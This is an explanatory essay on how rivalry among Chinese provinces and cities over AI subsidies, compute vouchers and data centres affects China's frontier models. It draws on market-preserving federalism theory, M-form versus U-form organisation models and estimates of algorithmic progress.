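# Does competition among China's provinces and cities strengthen or fragment its frontier AI?

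## How China's local governments compete over AI

Chinese provinces, cities and counties compete for artificial intelligence (AI) companies, data centres, investment and skilled people. They competed in much the same way over solar panels and electric cars, and the central government has since made AI a national priority. Analysts disagree about how this rivalry affects China's frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Some credit it with useful experiments and fast growth, while others think it spreads scarce chips and researchers over sites too small to matter.

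### Governments and what they offer

Four levels of government matter for AI: the centre, 31 provincial-level regions on the mainland, some 330 prefecture-level units (most of them cities), and more than 2,800 counties and urban districts. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are cities that rank as provinces. Unlike American states, China's local governments hold no powers of their own. At each level the Communist Party chooses the leaders of the level below, and local assemblies then confirm the governors and mayors.

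Local governments do about 85 percent of the spending in China's main public budget, partly with transfers from the central government. They also control the supply of land, own companies, and run bureaus to attract investors. These resources give mayors a good deal of freedom in how they achieve results, though they answer to their superiors for them. Superiors reward visible achievements in the sectors that the central government favours, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy for AI. The central government announces the goals, and local officials work out most of the details. In August 2025, for example, it announced AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through six broad areas of economic and public life.

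They have a fairly standard set of things to offer an AI company:

- Government venture funds buy stakes in it, directly or through other funds.
- Computing vouchers pay part of its bill for rented compute, the processing capacity that AI models need for training and use.
- Places with spare electricity and land offer both cheaply to anyone who will build a data centre.
- Incubators provide free offices, and some localities guarantee founders' loans.
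- Cities help with hiring through housing, cash for new arrivals and easier residence permits.

Local governments compete most visibly through vouchers that help companies rent compute for training. The national planning commission encouraged the vouchers in December 2023, and the places that now issue them include Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong and Henan. A voucher typically covers 30 to 60 percent of the rental cost. American Affairs reports that a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million, and Shanghai offers to cover 80 percent of training fees. The city of Beijing repays 40 percent of the bill if the chips are Chinese and 30 percent if they are foreign, so its subsidy also serves the national aim of self-reliance. Hangzhou also gives cash prizes of one million yuan to a company that releases its model openly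 and five million yuan for products that factories can use.

### How far the contest has spread

In 2026, local governments have been publishing plans through 2030 to match the national Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. All 31 provincial plans mention AI and computing power, and 30 mention large models, according to *解码省级“十五五”规划纲要丨差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026) in the Xinhua newspaper 经济参考报. Fewer mention the underlying hardware, with 25 naming semiconductors, 23 chips and 21 integrated circuits. The newspaper attributes this to the higher cost of entry. If it is right, local governments are crowding most into the fields that are easiest to enter.

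In July, Chongqing's government set a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of its "intelligent economy" by 2030 (重庆市人民政府, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, 2026). Poorer regions are enthusiastic too. Guangxi, on the border with Vietnam, uses the term AI 188 times in its plan and hopes to become China's AI gateway to Southeast Asia. Journalists at Shanghai's Jiefang Daily used an AI tool to analyse the 31 regional plans and found that Guangxi's devotes the largest share of its text to AI (张, 崔 and 狄, *拆解了31省市超200万字的“十五五”规划文本，我们发现了这些“热词*, 2026). The Securities Daily reports that several of the more specialised plans that followed over the summer promise to attract and nurture AI companies of different sizes (证券日报, *多地发布“十五五”专项规划 重点发力“人工智能+”行动*, 2026).

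One figure in circulation is that 119 of 293 Chinese cities name AI in their new plans. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary on computing centres, repeats the count of 119, which comes from the City Research Institute of Yicai, a Shanghai financial news group. The 293 is the number of prefecture-level cities in China. Yicai's researchers used the 291 plans that were public, out of 297 cities including the four provincial-level ones. The share is about two in five whichever total is used.

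Two in five cities is a smaller share than all of the provinces, probably because the institute counted only cities that list AI as an industry to build up, which is a stricter test than mentioning it. AI ranked fourteenth on the institute's list, behind high-end equipment (217 cities) and new materials (212). The "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft ranked first, with 257 cities, up from 23 in the previous round of plans.

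That jump is a reason to treat all such counts with care. *壹快评｜257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？* (秦, 2026), a Yicai editor's column on the study, points out that the average city replaced about eight of the industries in its plan, nearly half the list, in five years. Cities most often name food processing and modern farming as their present mainstays. The column's explanation is that a local government that ignores a nationally favoured industry risks losing out in the next round of funding and appraisals, whereas one that writes it into a plan has at least kept up on paper. The 119 is therefore a count of intentions and doesn't show how many cities have put serious money into AI, let alone into frontier models.

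Competition also occurs below the level of the big cities. *上海重构产业地图逻辑，市区协同布局万亿级赛道* (金, 2026) reports that Shanghai's government is concerned about its districts duplicating projects and pitching to the same investors. The city's latest industrial plan steers AI mainly towards two districts, Pudong and Xuhui. Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei province, has few universities or laboratories, but its cool climate and cheap hydropower have enabled it to host an AI computing centre of about 150 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) presents the centre as a model of using local strengths, though its capacity is less than a ten-thousandth of the national total given in the same article.

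### What a frontier model takes, and who builds them

Very few of the companies that local governments court are trying to build a frontier model. The city of Beijing had 259 large models on file with regulators by late July, and Shanghai had 169 by the end of June. Most such models serve a single industry or are adapted from someone else's model.

Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips in one cluster, joined by links fast enough for them to work on a single model. Each chip handles part of the calculation and has to exchange results with the others every few seconds or faster, for weeks or months. Slow links leave the chips waiting, so ten separate centres with a thousand chips each are a poor substitute for one centre with ten thousand. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model describes training on 2,048 Nvidia chips for just under two months, at a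 cost of about $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Frontier training has grown a good deal since then.

Researchers rely on smaller trial runs to test ideas about data, model design and training methods, and they discard most of those ideas before committing the big cluster. A developer therefore needs people who can tell a promising result from a fluke, and enough spare compute for many failed experiments. It also needs money on a scale that few cities could match. 赛格大道 notes that Alibaba at one point planned to invest 380 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) in AI over three years. Hangzhou's most generous voucher would make no visible difference to a company that size, though it could matter a lot to a start-up with thirty employees.

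Eight companies train China's strongest general models, and they have their headquarters in just four cities.

| Developer | Headquarters | Founders | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng, 2023 | Founder-controlled; grew out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Jack Ma and partners, 1999 | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | Beijing | Yang Zhilin and colleagues, 2023 | Founders, venture investors and technology companies, including Alibaba |
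| Zhipu | Beijing | Researchers from Tsinghua University, 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026; early backers included local state funds |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Zhang Yiming and colleagues, 2012 | Global investors, founders and staff; a state entity holds 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Yan Junjie and colleagues, 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
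| StepFun | Shanghai | Jiang Daxin and colleagues, 2023 | Founders, venture investors, Tencent and Shanghai state funds |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Ma Huateng and partners, 1998 | Listed in Hong Kong; the Dutch group Prosus is the largest shareholder |

No local government founded any of them, although Zhipu came out of a public university and state funds hold stakes in several. The wider industry looks similar. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reviewed more than 6,000 entries in the registers where companies must file their generative AI services. In *China's AI Landscape*, she concludes that private companies drive development more than the state does. She also finds that the companies cluster geographically, which she attributes partly to local governments competing with subsidies and other public money.

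### Strength or fragmentation

The case for local rivalry starts from the fact that ministry officials cannot know in advance which founder or technical approach will succeed. Where many governments have money to spend, a founder whom one city turns down can try another, and a city that treats its companies badly will lose them. Governments also copy policies that seem to work, as they did with the vouchers. Economists who study China's earlier growth call this kind of system market-preserving federalism, and they give local competition much of the credit for that growth.

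Supporters add that localities need not all end up doing the same thing. American Affairs argues that they copy one another's policy tools but take on different economic roles, with inland provinces supplying land, power and data centres to companies on the coast. An analyst quoted in 经济参考报 compares the result to a body, with the city of Beijing as the brain and the Yangtze delta around Shanghai as the trunk. Chinese state media like this account, and it is partly true, since the eight developers are geographically concentrated and the cheap power is inland. But much of the evidence for it comes from the local governments' own plans, and a provincial government has good reason to describe its plan as distinctive.

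The critics' best argument is that a frontier model, unlike a car or a solar panel, requires a minimum scale of effort. Local rivalry may have worked for those goods, since even a glut of factories left the world with cheap products. But twenty medium-sized clusters can't substitute for a large one, and ten second-rate models are no closer to the frontier than one. Because American export controls restrict access to the most advanced chips, a chip that stands idle in a county's computing centre may be one that a leading developer wanted and couldn't get.

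Critics also doubt that local officials will correct the mistake on their own. 赛格大道 argues that their superiors judge them on investment, server racks and total computing capacity, while companies care about the hourly price of using a chip and whether the cluster keeps running, and that the two sets of measures are not linked. The central government shares at least some of the worry. On 3 November Ren Zhongbao, an official at the national planning commission, said that some places showed signs of following fashion and crowding into the same fields, according to *事关万亿新兴支柱产业动向，发改委最新定调* (祝, 2026). He was speaking of future industries in general, including robotics and quantum technology, so his remark is weaker evidence about AI models than it might seem.

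Fragmentation harms frontier AI only to the extent that local governments tie up chips, money or people that the leading developers could have used. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened to those resources otherwise. For example, it is unclear whether Lichuan's chips would have gone to DeepSeek if the county had not built a computing centre. They may have been of a kind that no frontier developer would want for training, or the county might have spent the money on a road instead.

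Rivalry among companies is different from rivalry among places, and either can exist without the other, so China's many competing AI labs are also weaker evidence than both camps tend to assume. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely in San Francisco, and neither is there because the city offered larger subsidies than another. Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance are rivals within Beijing, as DeepSeek and Alibaba are within Hangzhou. China could have had all five without any competition among its cities, or a single national lab whose data centres many cities competed to host.

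Crediting local rivalry with a strong lab requires evidence that a city's money, compute or other help got the lab started or kept it from failing, and that the city acted because it was competing with others. Blaming local rivalry for fragmentation requires the same kind of evidence. When Alibaba and Tencent each build a training cluster, for example, they split China's chips because the two companies are competing with each other, and the split would remain even if cities stopped bidding.

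## Market-preserving federalism and its five conditions

Economists who credit local competition with much of China's growth rely on a theory drawn from English and American history. Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, started from the dilemma that markets need a government strong enough to enforce contracts and protect property, but a government that strong can also seize people's wealth. Investors who expect the government to seize their wealth will hold back from investing.

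Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism helped England and the United States out of this dilemma because it left much of the economy to local governments that the centre could not easily overrule. England was never formally a federation, but after the Crown lost much of its power in the late seventeenth century, the national government could, on Weingast's account, no longer enforce the guilds' restrictions everywhere. Manufacturers in the north, far from the old commercial centres, worked under looser local rules, and the industrial revolution began there. Gomes (2018), in *The mainstream economics interpretation of the local state and central-local relations*, retells this history and considers the theory built on it far too simple for China.

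### How competition disciplines local governments

Market-preserving federalism relies on competition among a country's local governments. Suppose a province imposes heavy fees on its factories. Their costs rise, and competitors in other provinces undersell them. Investors build their next factory elsewhere, and workers follow the jobs. The province then collects less tax, which gives its officials a reason to drop the fees even if they don't care about markets. For the same reason, they will want to provide good roads, reliable power and some security for property.

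This works only if goods, capital and workers can cross the provincial border. A province that can keep out its neighbours' products is free to treat its own firms as it likes. It also works only if nobody makes up the lost revenue. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the expectation of rescue a "soft budget constraint". He was writing about socialist factories whose losses the state always covered, but a mayor who expects the province to repay the city's debts likewise has little reason to ask whether a project will pay. In a 1997 article, Qian and Weingast treated rescue as the other half of the original dilemma. The state has to convince people that it won't seize the gains from success and that it won't pay for failure.

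Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, applied the theory to China. They set five conditions for a federalism that preserves markets:

1. Governments form a hierarchy, and each level has a defined sphere in which it can act on its own.
2. Local governments have the main authority over the economy in their territory.
3. The national government can police a common market and keep goods, capital and labour moving between localities.
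4. Governments share little revenue and can borrow only within limits, so that all of them face hard budgets.
5. The division of powers is durable, so that the national government cannot change it alone or under pressure from the localities.

The five conditions do not include elections, individual rights or a written constitution, which is why Weingast, Qian and Montinola could apply them to a one-party state. They thought that China partly met the conditions. They give their fullest evidence in the working paper behind the article, circulated under the same title in 1994.

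Townships and villages came closest to meeting the five conditions. The enterprises they owned produced between a quarter and a third of China's industrial output by the end of 1992. These governments had no authority to put up trade barriers and could not cover their enterprises' losses indefinitely. In 1989, about three million of these enterprises went bankrupt or changed hands, while the state rescued almost all of its own loss-making firms. Counties, cities and provinces had softer budget constraints and more ways to keep competitors out.

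Weingast and colleagues also found provinces learning from one another. In 1989 the conservative north-eastern province of Heilongjiang spent heavily trying to limit price rises on 383 goods. Guangdong, in the south, had freed the same prices and got a similar result without the spending. Heilongjiang reportedly then gave up its scheme.

### Tax shares and hard budgets

Local officials have more reason to want growth if their government keeps the proceeds. From 1980 to 1993, each province contracted with the centre over how much revenue to hand over. Weingast and colleagues list the 35 contracts in force from 1988, which the centre made with provinces and some large cities. Nineteen let the local government keep all additional revenue covered by the contract, and another ten did so once revenue growth passed an agreed rate.

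Jin, Qian and Weingast (2004), in *Regional Decentralization and Fiscal Incentives*, tested whether this made a difference. The correlation between what a province collected and what it spent was about four times as high after the reforms as before them, so a province that raised more money usually had more to spend. They also found that where a province's contract let it keep a larger share of additional revenue, private and other non-state firms grew faster and state firms underwent more reform. This result held when they controlled for the usual measure of fiscal decentralisation. It is good evidence that fiscal incentives matter, though the centre negotiated these contracts one by one, and a province with good prospects may have obtained better terms.

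Competition might also harden budgets, and Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland explained how in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint* (1998). In an invented example, a city has one million yuan to spend on either rescuing a failing factory, which is worth 1.3 million to its officials, or building a road, which is worth 1.1 million. The officials rescue the factory. But if investors can choose among cities, the road may also attract a new plant worth 0.4 million. The road is then worth 1.5 million, so the officials refuse the rescue, and factory managers who foresee this will be more careful. Qian and Roland also argued that a city can't pay for rescues with easy credit if the centre controls the money supply while localities control their own budgets.

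Qian and Roland recognised that the first effect leads cities to spend more on roads than they would otherwise choose. When every city builds them, investors end up spread much as before. Cities can use AI computing centres to attract investors in the same way. Qian and Roland's model also rests on the assumption that the failing firm can't move. An AI start-up can, and a city may find it harder to refuse support to a struggling company when another city is making it an offer.

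In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman doubt that budgets hardened, reasoning that if the share of loss-making firms keeps rising, somebody must be covering the losses. The best reply concerns a slightly later period than the theory was first meant to explain. In *From Federalism Chinese Style to Privatization Chinese Style*, Cao, Qian and Weingast describe how, after 1994, counties sold off small state firms and cities laid off surplus workers on a large scale. They name harder budgets as one of the reasons.

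By then, however, the centre had taken back much of the tax revenue and tightened its control of credit. This fits Qian and Roland's second effect better than their first, and suggests that central control of money did at least as much as local competition to harden budgets.

### Whether local powers were durable

For the fifth condition, Weingast and colleagues relied mainly on an episode after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, when Premier Li Peng tried to take investment and financial powers back from the provinces. The governor of Guangdong refused, others followed, and the attempt failed. Weingast and colleagues inferred that local governments had become strong enough to protect the reforms. They also reported that many officials in rich regions no longer wanted promotion, since they had more freedom and money where they were.

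Cai and Treisman add that Beijing later moved the governor, Ye Xuanping, to a ceremonial post in the capital. They see the period's main conflict as one between pro-market and conservative factions in Beijing, each with allies at every level of government. Local leaders who experimented had patrons at the top, and the centre sometimes pushed reform on reluctant provinces, as when it sent a reformer to run conservative Shandong in 1985. Some of the most important changes also came before the decentralisation that supposedly produced them. Farming households in Anhui and Sichuan began to work their own plots in the late 1970s, before the tax contracts started.

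In *The Institutional Foundations of China's Reforms and Development* (2010), Chenggang Xu, an economist then at the University of Hong Kong, gives the provinces a larger part in the same events. He notes that national policy still forbade changes to collective farming when the leaders of Anhui and Sichuan let a few localities try them. Good results then helped reformers in Beijing win over doubters. On this view factions and local experiments needed each other, which seems more plausible than either account alone. But the fifth condition still fails, because in 1994 the centre rewrote the tax system, and the local share of tax revenue fell from about 70 to 40 percent.

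### Careers under central control

If Beijing could take back revenue and remove governors, something other than secure local powers must have made officials pursue growth. Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer looked for it in a comparison with Russia, which had also decentralised but whose local governments tended to obstruct new firms. Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, reduced the choice facing a local government to one inequality. It will support growth if

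*p × a × y > b*

Here *y* is the additional revenue from growth and *a* is the share of it that the local government keeps. The private gain from blocking growth, such as bribes or favours from established firms, is *b*. The last term, *p*, is the official's chance of staying in office after supporting growth divided by the chance after blocking it.

Chinese provinces kept about 80% of additional revenue, while Russian local governments kept roughly 10%. The figures cover different levels of government, and Blanchard and Shleifer call the comparison preliminary. They put more weight on *p*, which was very large in China because the Communist Party could dismiss a governor who blocked growth. Russian governors, by contrast, had to win elections that Moscow could barely influence. If *p* is large enough, a government will support growth even when it keeps little of the revenue. Blanchard and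 Shleifer concluded that local competition worked in China because the central government controlled local officials' careers.

The fiscal explanation is still needed alongside theirs. The Party controlled careers in every province, yet Jin and colleagues found more private growth in provinces that kept more revenue. The inequality also assumes that the centre wants growth, or at least wants it more than the localities do. Blanchard and Shleifer defend that assumption only for an economy in transition from planning, where local governments are closer to the old state firms than the centre is.

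Xu goes further and rejects the word federalism for China. He calls the system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism". Localities run most of the economy, but the centre appoints and promotes their leaders, whereas in the federal theories voters choose them. Xu also points out that provinces competed fiercely in the 1980s, when workers could not yet move freely and capital moved even less, so the threat of losing workers and capital can't have started this competition. He thinks officials were competing for promotion, and that their superiors could compare their performance because most provinces had a similar range of industries (the "M-form" of organisation).

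Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005), whose results Xu reports, found statistical evidence for such a contest among 254 provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995. When a province's growth was one standard deviation above the average, its leader's chance of promotion was about a third higher than usual (for example, 12% instead of 9%). Growth that far below average raised the chance of removal by a similar proportion. A related study found that leaders also did better if they outperformed their own predecessor.

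The finding is open to question. Beijing may have sent its favourites to provinces that were about to do well, and Xu concedes that no study has cleanly ruled this out. He replies that governors did lose their jobs after years of poor growth, which is hard to explain if growth did not affect careers. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), found no evidence that growth raised the rank of Central Committee members. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected mattered instead. The Party's personnel department also told its local branches in 2013 to stop ranking officials by economic growth alone.

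A contest over AI would be harder to judge than one over growth. Every province can report its economic growth, but only four contain any of the eight leading developers, so superiors can't rank all 31 by the quality of their models. They can compare how much each has invested and built. Blanchard and Shleifer add that officials have little reason to choose policies whose benefits arrive after they have left the post. A data centre can open within a mayor's term, while a research group may need much longer to produce a strong model.

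### Closed local markets

Officials who want growth in their own province may try to get it at their neighbours' expense. Weingast and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the car industry as an example. In 1992 China made about 1.2 million vehicles in more than 126 assembly plants spread across almost every province. That was around 10,000 vehicles per plant, far too few to be efficient. They blamed both national tariffs and barriers between provinces, and cited a report that one province had refused licence plates to unauthorised cars made elsewhere.

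The economist Alwyn Young argued in *The Razor's Edge* (2000) that partial reform produced such barriers. Planners had set prices to concentrate profits in manufacturing. Once the centre loosened its control, local governments everywhere rushed into the most profitable industries. When their factories began to undercut one another, the governments protected them by closing local markets to outside goods. This left a fragmented country in which provinces made goods that others could have made better.

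Young's critics accept that the barriers existed but dispute that they kept getting worse. Chong-En Bai and colleagues (2004), for instance, found that regional specialisation fell in the mid-1980s and then rose again. The first step in Young's argument still applies to AI. The central government favours AI, which makes the industry attractive to every local government at once, much as planned prices once did for manufacturing.

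Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997), questioned whether local politicians want open markets. A governor may gain more by looking after a well-connected local company than by attracting new ones, and competition among provinces won't necessarily change that. Defenders can answer that the five conditions are meant to identify the federations where competition helps. Weingast and colleagues themselves expected that without a common market some provinces would open up while others closed off. This answer is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can usually explain a failure afterwards by finding a condition the country did not meet.

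### The five conditions in today's AI sector

The first two conditions hold in practice, though not in law. Provinces and cities decide for themselves how to use land, vouchers and venture funds, which are the main things an AI company wants from them. The centre controls other matters, including the rules for public AI services and the policy on imported chips. More local freedom appears to help growth. Xu reports a study of 14 cities, including Shenzhen, to which the centre granted greater autonomy from their provinces in the 1980s. The change raised their income per head by about 9 percent and their investment per head by about 80 percent, compared with similar cities.

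China has a common market for finished models. DeepSeek can serve a customer in Chengdu over the internet as easily as one in Hangzhou, and anyone can download the models it releases openly. No city could protect a weak local model for long by keeping out better ones, as provinces once did with cars. Cities are more likely to protect local companies through government contracts and subsidies. They generally reserve their computing vouchers for locally registered companies, and Beijing has recently introduced rules to limit such favouritism.

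Capital and people, the other part of the third condition, move much more freely than they did when the provinces Xu describes began to compete. Founders can choose their city, and skilled workers can usually get a residence permit. State investors often require a company to open a local office or plant in return for their money, which makes it somewhat harder for the company to leave. The larger problem is that the threat of departure restrains only governments that have companies or workers to lose. Hangzhou would suffer if its AI companies left, but a county with none risks only the money it spends, so its restraint depends largely on whether it has to bear its own losses.

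China often fails to meet these conditions, most clearly the fourth, which requires local governments to live within their budgets without expecting a bailout. They collect little more than half of public revenue, far less than they spend, so they depend heavily on transfers from the central government. Elsewhere, large and lasting local deficits are most common where local governments depend on transfers and can also borrow easily. In 2014 China's cabinet declared that the central government would not rescue indebted localities. But in November 2024 the national legislature let them issue six trillion yuan of new bonds to replace debts they had kept off their books. They still have to repay the money, so this was not a full bailout, but it made their past overborrowing cheaper and gave local officials reason to expect more help.

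China also fails the fifth condition, that local powers be durable, as the 1994 tax reform showed. The theory requires this because it treats central interference as the main danger to investors. For frontier AI, however, Beijing's power to intervene may be useful if scarce chips would otherwise end up in too many places.

When there is a common market but budgets are soft, the theory gives different predictions for models and computing centres. Weingast and his co-authors thought China had too many small car plants because governments protected them, and that open competition would have closed most of them, so they did not see fragmentation as an inevitable result of local competition. AI models compete in an open national market, so weak ones should lose their customers and the industry should consolidate around a few strong companies. A local computing centre can survive without many customers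 as long as a government pays its bills, so too many centres should remain.

The second prediction has a precedent in the development zones of the early 1990s, areas where local governments offered land and tax breaks to investors. The number of zones went from 117 in 1991 to an estimated 2,700 in 1992. Weingast and colleagues cite a report that only 2 percent of the zones founded in 1992 came into use. The rest lay idle, mostly on farmland. Investors had so many zones to choose from that they obtained extremely generous terms, and the localities received little of the income they had hoped for. AI companies that several cities want should be able to obtain similarly generous terms. Weingast and colleagues regarded the failures as a normal result of competition, which is reasonable if failed projects close and somebody else can use the land.

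Market-preserving federalism is a theory of how markets grow, not of how a country reaches a technological frontier. Most of the growth it was meant to explain came from firms making things that others already knew how to make, such as televisions and cars. The theory includes no minimum size below which an effort is useless, and it doesn't cover inputs that money can't readily buy more of, such as the advanced chips that American export controls keep scarce. Even if China met all five conditions, it could have a flourishing market in AI services but no frontier model.

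## The trade-off between many experiments and one large effort

Even without a market, a country has to choose between giving each region a complete job and dividing the work among specialists under central direction. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) models this choice mathematically to find out which arrangement is better at trying out ideas that may fail.

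### Four tasks and two ways to group them

The simplest organisation in the model makes two products, A and B, and each needs two processes, 1 and 2, so there are four tasks: 1A, 2A, 1B and 2B. A truck maker, for example, might build engines (process 1) and bodies (process 2) for two models of truck. An earlier version, *Coordinating Tasks in M-Form and U-Form Organisations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2003), treated A and B as regions, with China as the example of regional organisation and the Soviet Union of specialised ministries.

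A truck won't run unless its engine fits its body. Qian and colleagues call this kind of fit "attribute matching". They use "attribute compatibility" for the looser fit between similar tasks. For example, two truck models cost less to make if they share a transmission, but both still run if they don't.

In the M-form, one manager handles the engine and body of truck A, and another handles those of truck B. Each manager sees a whole truck and can match its parts perfectly, but the two units duplicate work and may become incompatible. In the U-form, one manager handles both engines and another handles both bodies. This keeps similar tasks compatible, but only the top manager can match engines with bodies, and must rely on messages from the managers below to do so.

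In every period the top manager has one new blueprint to try. Five quantities then decide how well each form does:

- *p* is the chance that a blueprint is good.
- *λ* is the chance that a message to the top manager is accurate.
- *s* is the share of a new blueprint's first-period gain that remains when the units are incompatible (1 means no loss).
- *C* is the cost of preparing two managers to carry out a blueprint, so one manager costs half of it.
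- *δ* is the discount factor, the present value of one yuan received a period later.

The organisation starts with an income of *R* per period. A good blueprint, properly carried out, adds *R* to every later period. A bad one costs *R* for one period, and then the managers drop it.

### When each form wins

Doing nothing is worth *R/(1−δ)*. If the U-form tries each blueprint on both products at once, its payoff is

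*U = −C/[2(1−δ)] + [pλ²R/(1−δ)] × [2 + δ/(1−δ)]*

The *λ* is squared because the messages about engines and about bodies must both be right. If the M-form does the same, its payoff is

*M(full) = −C/(1−δ) + [pR/(1−δ)] × [1 + s + δ/(1−δ)]*

Here *λ* drops out, since nobody has to report upwards, but the organisation pays to prepare two managers instead of one. The M-form can also try the blueprint in one unit and extend it to the other a period later if it works. With full compatibility (*s* = 1), that is worth

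*M(small) = −(1+pδ)C/[2(1−δ)] + [R/(1−δ)] × [1/2 + p/(1−δ)]*

The U-form has no equally good way to start small. If it changes only the engines, someone has to fit the new engines to the old bodies, then fit them again to the new bodies later.

To illustrate the difference, let *R*, *C* and *s* all equal 1, with *δ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.98.

| Chance that a blueprint is good | Doing nothing | M-form, one unit first | M-form, both units at once | U-form |
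|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | **14.3** | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 86.0 | 89.0 | **90.1** |

The M-form does better when most blueprints fail, because it confines each failure to half of the organisation. Waiting a period and preparing a second manager are wasteful when almost all blueprints succeed. In this example, the U-form does better than the M-form once the chance of success passes about 49 percent.

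However, the U-form's advantage depends on very accurate messages. If messages are accurate 97 percent of the time instead of 98, the M-form earns more even in the bottom row, and at 90 percent it earns more whatever the chance of success. More processes make the problem worse. With ten processes and 98 percent accuracy, all the messages are right only 82 percent of the time.

Qian and colleagues illustrate the U-form's strength with steel, where they think innovations were mostly small and safe. The Soviet steel industry, run by specialised ministries, raised output from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967. China's mostly regional steel industry went from 13.3 million tons in 1969 to 61.6 million in 1989. The comparison fits the model but is a weak test of it, because nobody measured the chance of success in steelmaking and the Soviet Union was rebuilding after the Second World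 War. Qian and colleagues illustrate the M-form's strength with China's farm reforms, which began in a few counties.

### What the model leaves out

Qian and colleagues deliberately leave incentive problems out of their model. Its managers all want what is best for the whole organisation, so a region that tries a bad blueprint gives it up after one period. A mayor whose career depends on the project may keep funding it, and then much of the M-form's advantage disappears.

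The model also allows only one new blueprint per period. The M-form does well in it because it can test that blueprint cheaply, whereas supporters of local rivalry usually have in mind many places trying different things at once.

There is no minimum size for a trial either. In a version with any number of regions, it is always best to try a risky blueprint in just one, even if that is only a thousandth of the organisation, because a single region reveals for certain whether the blueprint is good. That assumption is plausible for a farm contract but not for a method of training large AI models, which may work at one scale and fail at another.

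The assumption that matters most for AI is that central organisations can't run small trials. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues let the U-form try a blueprint on one product only, with both specialised units taking part. By their formula, its payoff in the top row of the table would be 14.4, slightly more than the M-form's 14.3. They consider such trials unrealistic, since both products may share a production line and the top manager may lack the attention to run old and new methods side by side. A large AI developer has little trouble with either, and routinely sets aside a few hundred chips for a trial while the rest of the cluster carries on. Many separate AI teams therefore need some other advantage over one big team, and the most likely is that they think independently.

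### An illustration with 100,000 chips

The following illustration, which uses invented numbers, adds parallel experiments and the disadvantage of being small. Suppose a country has 100,000 identical chips and can give them all to one team or divide them equally among five teams at five sites. Each team has a 20 percent chance of making a key advance, independently of the others.

With one team, the chance of an advance is 20 percent. With five, the chance that all fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. But each team has only a fifth of the compute.

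One measure of the disadvantage of splitting compute is a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Some of this error is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable, and the rest is called reducible loss. If reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, cutting compute to a fifth multiplies it by 5^0.05, or about 1.08, an increase of about 8 percent.

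The eight percent handicap is easier to judge as a delay. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. If that requirement falls sixfold every year, a team with a fifth of the compute can match today's large cluster after log 5 / log 6 = 0.9 years, or about eleven months. This result doesn't depend on the exponent of 0.05.

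The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, they compared smaller and larger models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to algorithms and data.

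Whether the five teams are worth eleven months depends on how big an advance they might find. If each team doesn't share its discoveries, the best of the five models will on average beat the single large one only if the advance cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 30 or more. (This averages the logarithm of effective compute, and 5 to the power 1/0.47 is about 30.) An advance of that size equals almost two years of ordinary progress, and few single ideas have produced that much.

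The comparison is also a little unfair to the single owner, who could hire all five teams, let them work separately and use the whole cluster for whatever they found. This would give a 67 percent chance of an advance with no loss of compute. But the teams may be hard to keep independent, because a manager who believes in one approach will tend to push everyone towards it. Teams in separate cities may not be independent either. If all five choose the same approach half of the time, the chance of an advance falls from 67 to 44 percent. If they always do, it falls to 20 percent, the same as for one team, and the country gains nothing from splitting its chips.

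### How much the handicap could vary

The eleven-month estimate is much less certain than it looks. Each Llama generation gives a different rate, and Ho and colleagues put the possible range between no improvement and fiftyfold a year. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Other estimates are lower. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests about 4.5-fold a year overall, but somewhat less than threefold counting only improvements in loss. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months up to 2019.

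| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay from having a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 37 months |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, loss only | under 3× | over 17 months |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, overall | 4.5× | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9× | 9 months |
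| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50× | 5 months |

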